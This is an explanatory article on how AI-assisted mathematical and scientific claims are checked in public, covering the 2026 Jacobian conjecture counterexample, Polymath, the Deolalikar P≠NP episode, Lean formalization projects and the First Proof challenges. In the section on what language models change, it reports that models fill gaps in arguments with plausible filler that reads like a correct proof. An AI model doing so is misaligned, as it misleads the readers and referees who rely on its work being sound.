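# Public checking of AI-assisted mathematical and scientific claims

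## What has to be checked, and why language models make it harder

Public checking of AI-assisted claims means openly examining whether a mathematical or scientific result obtained with a language model is correct. A language model is an AI system trained on text that writes arguments, code and papers in response to instructions. These systems now settle some questions that professional mathematicians had been unable to answer, but they also produce proofs that only look right. People have to tell the two apart, and many of them are volunteers. Most checking so far has been in mathematics, where reasoning alone can in principle establish whether a claim is true. Claims about the physical world usually need experiments as well.

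A conjecture is a statement that many mathematicians believe but nobody has proved or disproved. An open problem is a question with no published answer known to the people who keep track of it. A proof is a chain of logical steps that ends at the claim, each step following from earlier ones or from established results. Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, which use ordinary mathematical prose and leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. They often post a new proof online as a preprint, a paper that no journal has vetted yet, and then submit it to a journal. The editor asks one or more specialists to read it and recommend whether to publish it. This process, called peer review, is slow and can miss errors.

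A formal proof leaves nothing for the trained reader to fill in. Its author writes it in a programming language with exact rules, so that a program can check every step. Most recent formal proofs use Lean, which is both a language and a proof checker; Isabelle is another. A component of Lean called the kernel makes the final check of each step. The kernel is deliberately small so that people have less code to trust.

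### Five questions

Anyone who checks a claim has five things to find out, and the answers can differ.

1. Is the statement the one people care about?
2. Is the argument valid?
3. Is the result new, or is it a rediscovery, already in the literature?
4. How did the claimant produce it? This is its provenance: the model, the instructions, the human help, the cost, the failed attempts.
5. Does anyone understand it?

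An invented case shows how they can differ. Suppose a website lists as open the question of whether infinitely many fifth powers are each a sum of four smaller fifth powers. Lander and Parkin (1966) reported one example in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. A student gives the question to a language model and gets a three-line answer. Doubling all five numbers multiplies both sides of the equation by 2⁵, so it still holds, and the same is true for tripling them or multiplying them by any larger whole number.

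The argument is valid, Lean would accept a formal version of it, and a bright fourteen-year-old can follow it. But it is worthless, because the person who posted the question surely wanted examples that are not scaled copies of one another and forgot to say so. The student adds the missing condition, and the model returns a forty-page argument. The statement is now right, but a step on page 23 is false. Another attempt repairs the step, but a reader then recognizes the whole argument from a 1980s journal. The student, who cannot follow page 2, had no way to notice any of these problems.

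### What a check costs

The 1966 equation is about as cheap to check as a mathematical claim gets. The eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler had conjectured that, for any n above 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. For fifth powers that means at least five. Lander and Parkin exhibited four, and the check is arithmetic:

| Term | Value |
|---|---:|
| 27⁵ | 14,348,907 |
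| 84⁵ | 4,182,119,424 |
| 110⁵ | 16,105,100,000 |
| 133⁵ | 41,615,795,893 |
| Sum | 61,917,364,224 |
| 144⁵ | 61,917,364,224 |

Lander and Parkin found the numbers by a direct search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its day. A reader can confirm that Euler was wrong by doing the arithmetic, without trusting that machine or knowing anything about the search. Their note also says that the example is the smallest of its kind. Confirming that requires repeating the search, which now takes only a few lines of code on a laptop. Even a very short note can therefore contain two claims that take very different amounts of work to check.

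In July 2026 a language model produced something similar for a much more famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in its general form in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and give back just as many, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant, computed from its derivatives, measures how the map stretches or squashes space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible close to every point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, there must be another polynomial map that reverses the whole map.

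Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X on the night of 19–20 July that this is false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post, which thanks the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model, for working on it during the World Cup final. The map takes (x, y, z) to these three values:

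- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Refuting the conjecture requires two facts about the map. One is that different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. At (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term is zero and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). The input (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives the same output. Here 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first value is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also gives this output, because changing the signs of x and y leaves the first value alone and only flips the signs of the other two, which are zero.

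The other fact to check is that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, which takes longer by hand but is immediate with computer algebra. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called the whole verification "extremely quick" and then explained why the map was hard to find. A determinant built from polynomials of this size could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which must be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A blind search would therefore be very unlikely to find such a map.

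Many people checked. *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, a report by 李佳 (Li Jia) for a Chinese financial news site, describes replies on X from people who confirmed both facts by symbolic, numerical and exact rational arithmetic. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for checking them. Kevin Buzzard, an Imperial College London mathematician and a leading advocate of Lean, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that a Lean check existed by the time he woke up the next morning.

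The best-documented formal check uses Isabelle. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (20 July 2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz proved that the map's Jacobian determinant is identically −2, that the map sends three distinct points to the same image, and that it has no polynomial inverse. They also proved that the entries in their formal determinant are the map's partial derivatives, which guards against a correct proof about the wrong object. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every dimension above three. They make no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture remains open.

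Li cautioned that the problem would remain officially unsolved until there was a preprint and peer review. That advice is sensible for most claims but suits this one poorly, because a referee would have to repeat a calculation that strangers on X had already done.

Checking the counterexample took hours at most, but how it was found remains poorly documented. In July, Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* noted that outsiders had no details of how Alpöge prompted the model or what it wrote back. In September, van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond his use of Fable. A follow-up paper, *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), briefly gives a better record. It states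 that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro produced the paper's four-variable construction with no human intervention after the first prompt. Claude Fable 5, shown that example, then found one in three variables. The human author takes full responsibility for the work.

An explanation of the counterexample also came separately. Mathew told Roytburg that one can check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Explanations began to appear almost immediately. Tao wrote up a geometric one on 21 July. Gao (2026) credits David Speyer with one on 23 July, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao's paper, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extends the mechanism to every dimension above two. Van den Essen worked out a route to a counterexample using elementary mathematics and no AI.

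A fifty-page argument can't be checked by plugging in numbers. It may contain several hundred inferences, some of which depend on the author having understood cited papers correctly, and one false inference can invalidate the rest. A computer algebra system is of little use on most of it, so somebody qualified has to read every line.

A specialist can check a proof carefully, knowing that earlier attempts have failed, and still miss an error, as happened with the Jacobian conjecture. In November 2004 Mel Hochster, an algebraist at the University of Michigan, announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the two-dimensional case. His message, preserved in Agol (2004), *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, said that at least five incorrect proofs had been published and that he had therefore spent about a hundred hours checking every detail. He wrote, "It is correct," but the proof had a flaw. The only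 later account found for this report is a January 2006 comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, which says that Dean was still trying to repair the proof. Checking the 2026 counterexample did not require a specialist.

### What language models change

Spending a hundred hours reading such a manuscript is bearable when one turns up every few years. They were rare because writing a plausible fifty-page proof took months of work and training that few people have, and readers could recognize most cranks from the first page. A language model can now produce a plausible manuscript from a prompt after some waiting, but reading it takes as long as it did in 2004. Releasing manuscripts by the hundred makes this imbalance worse.

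Readers also can no longer rely on bad writing as a sign of bad mathematics. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, told Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, someone who emphasized the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal." Buzzard told Roytburg that models tend to fill gaps in an argument with plausible filler and, unlike a colleague, have no reputation to lose by it. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but readers still couldn't use the quality of the prose to find them, because it reads the same on pages with mistakes as on pages without.

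A working group of 16 researchers wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The first threat it lists is plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. It extends the warning to formal proofs, because problems can arise in translating between what the computer has checked and what people mean.

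In November 2025, mathematicians argued about AI-written proofs in a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025). Emily Riehl, whose talk had prompted the thread, observed that a human proof has more evidence behind it than the paper shows. The author can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. A model's text may lack this extra evidence. Riehl proposed holding machine-generated mathematical text to a higher standard and requiring a formal proof.

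Timothy Chow, another mathematician in the thread, objected that a properly vetted argument should count whatever its origin, and that human and machine work do not separate cleanly. He later came to think a double standard might do some good, but he worried that people would lie about using a language model if admitting it meant months of work in Lean. That worry seems hard to answer, and it means a rule intended to ensure validity could make it harder to find out how a proof was produced. Jason Rute had already met a doctoral student who got a key idea from a model and did not want to say so.

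The person who submits a proof may also be unable to explain it. Anthropic's account of a result on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, describes a user named Jarred whose input was mostly encouragement along the lines of "keep going." Claude ran copies of itself to review the proofs, look for counterexamples, and search 54 papers for earlier versions of the finding. It also recommended that a human number theorist validate the work, and Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined it. Nothing in Jarred's role required him to understand the mathematics. A referee who is stuck on a step normally asks the author about it, but an author who doesn't understand the proof can only pass the question to the model and send back another fluent answer.

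Buzzard told Live Science that mathematics already has papers with twenty authors in which nobody understands the whole, and that this is fine. He may be right, but in his example each author understands a part and can answer for it. The Leiden Declaration states that responsibility for correctness rests exclusively with the human authors, but being responsible for an error does not enable an author to find it.

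### Who does the checking

Crowdsourced checking here means checking by people outside the claimant's own team. Some are volunteers on forums and social media, like those who replied to Alpöge's post. Others are experts recruited by a challenge organizer or a laboratory to judge submissions. Others run checking programs on someone else's result, as Ramos and colleagues did, and may be programmers more than mathematicians. Anthropic's mathematicians reviewing the output of Anthropic's model do not count, though their review may be useful.

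The number of people who can help check a claim depends on the claim. Anyone with computer algebra software could confirm the −2 without knowing the purpose of the Jacobian conjecture, but checking Dean's proof required expertise like Hochster's, which few people have.

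## How proofs and findings were checked in public before language models

Mathematicians were checking each other's arguments on blogs well before language models could write them. On 27 January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, used his blog to invite anyone to help him attack a problem, in what he called the Polymath Project. The aim was to find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem using elementary counting arguments. Roughly, the theorem is that in a noughts-and-crosses grid with enough dimensions, marking a fixed share of the cells, however small, always completes a line. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) reprints part of an account in *Nature* in which Gowers and the writer Michael Nielsen describe the project's blogs and wiki as a shared short-term memory.

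*Massively Collaborative Mathematics* lists the rules Gowers set for comments. Each comment was to be short and contain one idea, and half-formed ideas were especially welcome. As a rule of thumb, people were to avoid comments that they had to work out on paper first. Others could read such a short comment in a minute and object before anyone had built on it. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* add that a project is a team effort and not a race, which removes the usual reason for keeping a doubtful idea private.

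Nielsen (2009), in *Update on the polymath project*, counted nearly 300 substantive comments by 9 February. Barany, in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, describes a group that ranged from amateurs to elite professionals and had its proof in six weeks. But the regular contributors soon dwindled to a handful of people Gowers already knew.

Extracts quoted in Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* show that Gowers wanted to know whether a crowd could solve a problem that does not naturally split into many subtasks. Terence Tao, who joined early, thought the key was to choose problems that do split. Fifteen more projects followed over the next decade. Tao nevertheless came to find the format limited, Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, because any participant might contribute a mistake. A moderator therefore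 had to check everything, and every new participant added to the moderator's work.

### The claimed proof that P ≠ NP

In August 2010 some of the same people applied these methods to someone else's finished manuscript, which concerned the best-known open problem in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* gives the example of a salesman who must visit 100 cities within a mileage limit. Adding up the miles on a proposed route is easy, but the fastest methods then known for finding a route within the limit took more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for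 settling the question.

On 6 August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, emailed 22 researchers a claimed proof that P and NP differ. *Origin of the Buzz* (Friedman, 2010) reproduces the email and a note in which Stephen Cook, who first formulated the P versus NP problem, called the proof a "relatively serious claim." The next day a blogger published the paper. According to *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd* (Lipton and Regan, 2013), the fullest account of what followed, Deolalikar had wanted the paper to stay in private circulation.

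Richard Lipton, a complexity theorist at Georgia Tech, posted about the paper on his blog on Sunday 8 August. Ken Regan of the University at Buffalo, who worked on the blog with him, had suspected a flaw after reading for forty minutes and described it in a comment on the post. By Monday evening, *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (Lipton, 2010) had sorted the comments into four main issues, with links to the comments behind each one. Overnight, Tao and others proposed a wiki on the Polymath model, and from then on people argued in the blog's comments and recorded the results on the wiki. Regan had spent one afternoon on the paper itself, and after that he mostly read and summarized what others were writing about it.

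Deolalikar's argument used a problem called k-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition specifies a value for each of k variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values meets every condition. Physicists had found that for large k, the solutions of random instances can be scattered in a complicated pattern. Deolalikar used a description of P from mathematical logic to argue that fast algorithms can produce only simpler patterns. If so, no fast algorithm solves k-SAT, and P ≠ NP.

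One group of critics checked whether the argument proved too much. Lipton (2010), in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*, explains that if nearly the same argument would also prove something false, the argument is wrong somewhere, even if nobody has found the error. He uses this test on his own work. The obvious candidate for the test was XORSAT, which replaces "or" in the conditions with "exclusive or." Its solutions can form similarly complicated patterns, but its conditions are linear equations, which a computer solves quickly.

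Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist, had a neater version. He started with an instance that has a solution and swapped each variable the solution makes true with its negation throughout. For example, "x or y" together with "not-x or y" has two solutions, both with y true. Swapping y for not-y gives two solutions with y false. They are as far apart as before, but now setting every variable to false works. This can be done for any solvable instance, so the pattern of solutions alone isn't enough to tell whether a problem is hard.

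Logicians found a different fault. Neil Immerman, whose theorem the paper relied on, wrote to Deolalikar, and Lipton (2010) published the letter with Immerman's permission on 12 August in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*. Deolalikar had restricted his logical formulas in a way he thought was harmless. Immerman showed that the restricted formulas no longer described all of P, so at best the paper separated NP from a class smaller than P. Urquhart (2010), in *P NP buzz*, pointed out that three other specialists, Albert Atserias, Anuj Dawar and Steven Lindell, had already made very similar objections. This agreement among specialists is better evidence of a flaw than the number of comments, which passed a thousand in a week.

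Tao found what Lipton and Regan regard as the most fundamental flaw. Deolalikar measured how complicated a set of solutions was by the number of parameters needed to describe it. He implicitly assumed that ignoring some of the variables would not increase this number. Ignoring variables is like looking at an object's shadow, which can be more complicated than the object. A solid with six faces, for example, can cast a shadow with eight sides. In the comments under *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old* (Lipton 2010), Tao wrote that a precise definition would have exposed the problem much sooner, probably to Deolalikar himself. He also credited the open format. The logicians' objections had led Deolalikar to promise to drop part of his machinery, and readers then looked harder at what remained.

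Deolalikar answered only some of the objections. He explained why he thought his argument did not apply to 2-SAT, an easy relative of the problem, and posted a three-page synopsis, but Lipton and Regan complained that he never addressed Immerman's main point. He then took the drafts off his website. A year later, *Deolalikar's Claim* (Lipton, 2011) reported that he still believed he had a proof, that he said a journal's referees were checking it, and that he would not let the public see the new version. By 2013 he had not retracted the claim. The crowd had found all the known major flaws in under two weeks, but it had no procedure for formally settling the matter.

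Russell Impagliazzo, a leading complexity theorist, was distressed that so many people were spending time on the paper, which he did not consider a serious attempt. An anonymous commenter asked whether people wanted this reaction every week, to every claimed solution of a famous problem. Tao replied that the public review had probably saved time, because dozens of experts would otherwise have read the paper privately, each repeating the same groundwork. Tao's argument is convincing for a single famous manuscript. But Science News reported that a dozen or so top researchers had dropped their other projects for a week, and with language models, such claims now do arrive weekly.

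### Letting a program check the contributions

In a comment on Lipton's anniversary post, a reader wished for a language in which mathematicians could write proofs that a computer could verify. Harvey Friedman, a logician who had taken part in the 2010 discussion, replied that proof checkers existed but that using them on new research proofs was "presently hopeless" in practice. He mentioned some very large special-purpose projects, such as Flyspeck.

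In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of text with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain but could not certify all the computing. Hales launched the Flyspeck project in 2003 to remove the remaining doubt. He and his collaborators divided the proof into the written argument, a computer classification of possible arrangements, and a large collection of inequalities, and checked them with two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle. In 2010 they published a list of errors in the original proof, none of them fatal. They finished in August 2014 and published *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, which has 22 authors, in 2017.

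In December 2020, Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at Bonn, asked for help checking a proof he had written with Dustin Clausen. Their theorem concerns what they call liquid vector spaces, and their attempt to rebuild parts of analysis on algebraic foundations depends on it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for the argument. Scholze wrote on Buzzard's blog that he had some lingering doubts himself. Johan Commelin led the volunteers who translated the proof into Lean, a project known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Scholze answered their questions when they reached steps that needed more detail.

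Spektrum's figure of half a year for confirming the proof covers only the central technical theorem, which the volunteers finished in mid-2021. They finished the full result in July 2022. They found small slips but no serious error, and Commelin found a way to avoid some of the heavier machinery. Scholze said the work had also shown him more clearly why his argument succeeded.

This kind of checking was slow. Floris van Doorn, who works on formalization at Bonn, told Spektrum that a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks to formalize, even when the computer already has all the concepts it uses. Tao tried to spread the work among more people. In November 2023, he and three colleagues had just proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets of numbers with unusually few distinct sums. Hartnett describes how Tao broke the proof into lemmas of about five lines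 and invited strangers to claim them in a chat thread. The project took three weeks. Lean checked the contributions, but Tao still kept the list of who was doing what by hand. Commelin wondered how well the approach would work for projects without Tao's name attached.

### Twenty-two million small questions

On 25 September 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which was made up entirely of small pieces. It was about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into a single element of the set, with no further rules. One can ask whether every magma that obeys one law, such as the commutative law x∘y = y∘x, must also obey another.

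Rock, paper, scissors shows that commutativity does not imply associativity. If x∘y means the winner, or x itself in a tie, the order of the players does not matter, so the operation is commutative. But it is not associative, because rock∘(paper∘scissors) is rock, while (rock∘paper)∘scissors is scissors. One small table of results is therefore enough to disprove the implication. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, so there are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions about whether one law implies another.

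*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty contributors divided the work. Organizers posted tasks on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A volunteer claimed a task by commenting on it, and a script stopped anyone else from claiming it at the same time. When the volunteer submitted a proof, the system checked it with Lean and two other tools. Organizers then reviewed the submission before adding it to the shared collection.

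A computer search through every magma with at most four elements found 524 tables that together settled 13.6 million questions, about 62 percent of the total. Automated theorem provers, older programs that search for proofs by fixed logical rules, settled many others. The participants had also hoped that language models would write many of the proofs, but the publicly available ones were much less useful than the theorem provers. Participants mainly used them to write code for the project's visualization tools.

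The easy questions were answered almost immediately, but the last few took months. In this table, the October figure of 362 comes from Bolan and colleagues, and the other intermediate figures come from Hartnett.

| Date | Questions still open |
|---|---:|
| 25 September 2024 | 22,028,942 |
| 16 October 2024 | 362 |
| After about a month | 238 |
| Late November 2024 | 138 |
| New Year 2025 | about 30 |
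| End of March 2025 | 4 |
| 14 April 2025 | 0 |

The hardest single case needed just over 4,000 lines of Lean from several people.

A Polymath moderator could never have read all this, and many of the informal proofs contained errors. Lean's kernel applied the same check to a proof from an unknown amateur as to one from Tao, so nobody had to judge contributors by their reputation. People still had to review the definitions and the surrounding software, because Lean could not confirm that these were correct. Contributors formalized 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations in Lean, and ordinary programs derived the rest of the 22 million results by simple rules, such as that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Bolan and colleagues acknowledge that this derivation took place outside Lean, though in principle it could be done inside.

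Some mathematicians doubted that the answers were worth having. John Baez called the project "a colossal waste of time." But when Tao later showed him a variant the project had produced of a standard tool called cohomology, Baez said the variant was new to him. Few research problems can be divided into parts so neatly, but the method has spread, and the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem now manages its tasks the same way.

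### The abc conjecture, where discussion failed

Nobody found a way to divide up Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c, but not always. In 5 + 27 = 32, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. The conjecture is that, for any fixed power above 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

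Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers totaling about 500 pages on his website in August 2012. They used a theory he had developed largely alone, with its own vocabulary. After workshops in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016, most outside specialists still could not say whether the proof worked. In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with him. Their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, identified a step in the third paper, Corollary 3.12, that they believed had no valid proof and could not be fixed with a small change. Mochizuki replied at length that they had oversimplified his theory by treating objects he deliberately keeps distinct as identical.

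Both sides posted their arguments online, and in April 2020 Scholze defended his in the comments of the physicist Peter Woit's blog. That month Mochizuki's institute announced that its journal had accepted the papers. Mochizuki was the journal's editor-in-chief but took no part in the decision. The journal published the papers in 2021, but the critics were not persuaded.

The dispute over Mochizuki's papers also had a public record and expert readers, and Mochizuki answered objections, arguably more fully than Deolalikar had. But Deolalikar's paper borrowed from established fields, so logicians could test the logic without first mastering the physics. Several of them independently reached the same objection, and Lipton, Regan and Tao could combine it with the others. Mochizuki's readers had to accept a good deal of his theory before they could assess the disputed step. Most of the people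 who said they understood the theory were close to him, and the two sides had no intermediary they both trusted. A formal proof might have avoided this problem, but nobody had written one when the journal published the papers.

### Published papers and a claimed superconductor

Outside mathematics, PubPeer has let people comment on published papers, often anonymously, since 2012. It works best for faults that a reader can see on the page, such as one image appearing twice under different labels. In January 2014 *Nature* published two papers by Haruko Obokata and colleagues, who claimed that a brief acid bath could turn ordinary mouse cells into stem cells. Within weeks PubPeer users pointed out suspicious images, and the stem-cell researcher Paul Knoepfler used his blog to collect reports from other laboratories that had failed to repeat the work. The commenters could not establish what had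 happened without the laboratory's records. Riken, the Japanese institute where Obokata worked, had access to those records and found misconduct that April. *Nature* retracted both papers on 2 July.

A claim about a material is harder to check by reading than a proof is. On 22 July 2023 a South Korean team posted two preprints announcing that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127 °C. Known superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure. The recipe used common ingredients, so laboratories around the world and some amateurs tried it. Andrew McCalip, an engineer at a space company in California, streamed his attempt live, and volunteers kept running lists of the results.

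For about two weeks the lists were confusing, because some groups filmed flakes that partly floated above a magnet and others found nothing. A failed attempt proved little, since the sample might have been badly made. Explanations for the original observations settled the matter. A group at Peking University showed that ordinary magnetism could make a flake half float. Researchers in Beijing traced the sudden drop in resistance to copper sulfide, an impurity left by the recipe. Copper sulfide changes structure near the temperature where the Korean team had seen the drop. Then a group at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew crystals of LK-99 without the impurity and found that they were insulators. *Nature* reported on 16 August, less than four weeks after the preprints appeared, that LK-99 was not a superconductor. The Korean team did not withdraw its claim.

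## Challenges with secret answers, fixed budgets and prizes

A mathematician who has solved a problem but not yet published the solution can use the problem to test a language model. They can compare the model's answer with their own, and they know the model can't have copied it from a published source. Readers of Deolalikar's manuscript in 2010 did not have this advantage, because they had no correct proof to compare it with.

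First Proof is a series of tests run by university mathematicians. AI companies sometimes pay mathematicians around $5,000 to write a test problem, and Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, a founder of First Proof, had declined such an invitation. He wanted "a broader, independent and public effort," he says in *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, 2026). An existing test, FrontierMath, belongs to the research organization Epoch AI. Nearly all its problems are private, but OpenAI, which funded it, can see some of the problems and solutions. Every FrontierMath answer is a number or a formula, so a program can grade it, whereas First Proof requires proofs, which people have to read.

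### A week of attempts by anyone

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research. Most were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), they had proved each answer in about five pages or less and had never put the proofs online or presented them in a talk. They posted encrypted answers at the same time and released the readable versions on 13 February. The encryption prevented models from finding the answers on the web and the mathematicians from quietly changing them after seeing what the models produced.

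To choose the ten questions, the organizers tested about twenty on models from Google and OpenAI. They turned off the setting that allows training on user conversations, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for thirty. The companies may therefore have had some of the questions before the public did, though not the answers.

In the organizers' own tests, each model got one try at each question. The Greek news site Gazzetta's *Πέρασε η AI το πιο δύσκολο τεστ μαθηματικών;* reports that the models produced convincing proofs for all ten questions, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct. One of the two was almost identical to an existing proof.

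OpenAI claimed a much higher count for a model it was still training. It posted attempts at all ten questions at midnight Pacific time on 14 February. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that six of them (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. The organizers' commentary and other readers' analysis then cast doubt on the proof for question 2. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, OpenAI said it now believed that proof was wrong, that at least five of the others were probably right, and that several were still under review.

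OpenAI's five can't be compared with the organizers' two because OpenAI's staff intervened. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and passed work between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

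Retrying alone can greatly change a score. Suppose a system solves a problem three times in ten. Given three independent tries, it will solve the problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If someone picks out the successful attempt and publishes only that, the system looks more than twice as capable as it is. The result also depends on that person's ability to recognize a good proof.

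Other people had less to report. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed answers to questions 3 and 10, subject to an audit. Their first lesson was that one prompt isn't enough. Althofer and Wolz (2026), two retirees, describe in *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition* how they had several AI systems pass the questions back and forth, and found most of the answers not fully satisfying.

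People disagreed about whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The blogger siliconreckoner, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, said its human input was strictly against them, but the organizers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules about how people worked on the questions. The organizers had more trouble assessing the submissions. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, they found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and sometimes struggled to tell how much of the work the AI had done alone. Gazzetta reports the view of Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto, that it is often harder to judge whether a proof is original than to confirm that it is correct.

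### The organizers run the tests themselves

In the second batch, the organizers ran each AI system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they copied the system's code and the ten problems onto a rented computer, started it, and collected whatever it had written within 24 hours. Nobody could give the system hints during the run. Entrants also had to agree in advance that First Proof would publish all the output, logs and code, so a company could not announce its successes and hide its other results.

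Every system had to run on models that were publicly available by 28 May 2026. Harvard FAS reports that the organizers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. This made the results less impressive than they might have been, but anyone who could pay for the same systems could try them.

Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times, for example to split up a problem or criticize a draft. A team mostly from ETH Zurich built ProofCouncil, a UCLA team that includes Terence Tao built the Moonshot Harness, and two Princeton researchers built Momus.

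The organizers also tightened secrecy by having authors promise not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless its provider was required to keep no data. Under those terms, they tried each problem on several strong models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. These trials led them to drop two other candidates, one because it followed immediately from a published result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer could be quickly derived. This screening mattered because the systems could fetch papers during the test. Since the ten problems were ones that other models had just failed to solve, a score of six out of ten does not mean that a system can solve 60 percent of the questions that come up in research.

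Each author also wrote a statement before the tests about what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. Without one, it would be easy to decide afterwards that any problem a machine had solved must have been routine. The statements turned out to be poor predictors:

| Problem | Authors' estimate of difficulty | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---:|
| 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes | about two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
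| 6, on lattices built from trees | four to five months of serious effort by two people | 2 of 3 |
| 7, on a space built from crossing curves | a few hours | 4 of 4 |

For Problem 8, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that a sufficiently advanced AI system would give a clear and correct verification, but none of the four systems did.

### What thirty referees decided

The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three experts graded each solution, which carried a random animal name such as Badger or Marmot to hide the system behind it. They chose from four grades, the ones a journal might use:

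- **Essentially flawless:** any disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** there is a flaw that would take significant work to fix.
- **Reject:** the strategy can't clearly be saved.

Some referees asked where minor revisions end and major ones begin. The organizers told them to imagine handing the error to a mathematician who knew the area. If the referee would be confident enough of the repair not to need to see it, the revision was minor. The top two grades counted as a pass. The editors read all the reports and settled on one verdict per solution:

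| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

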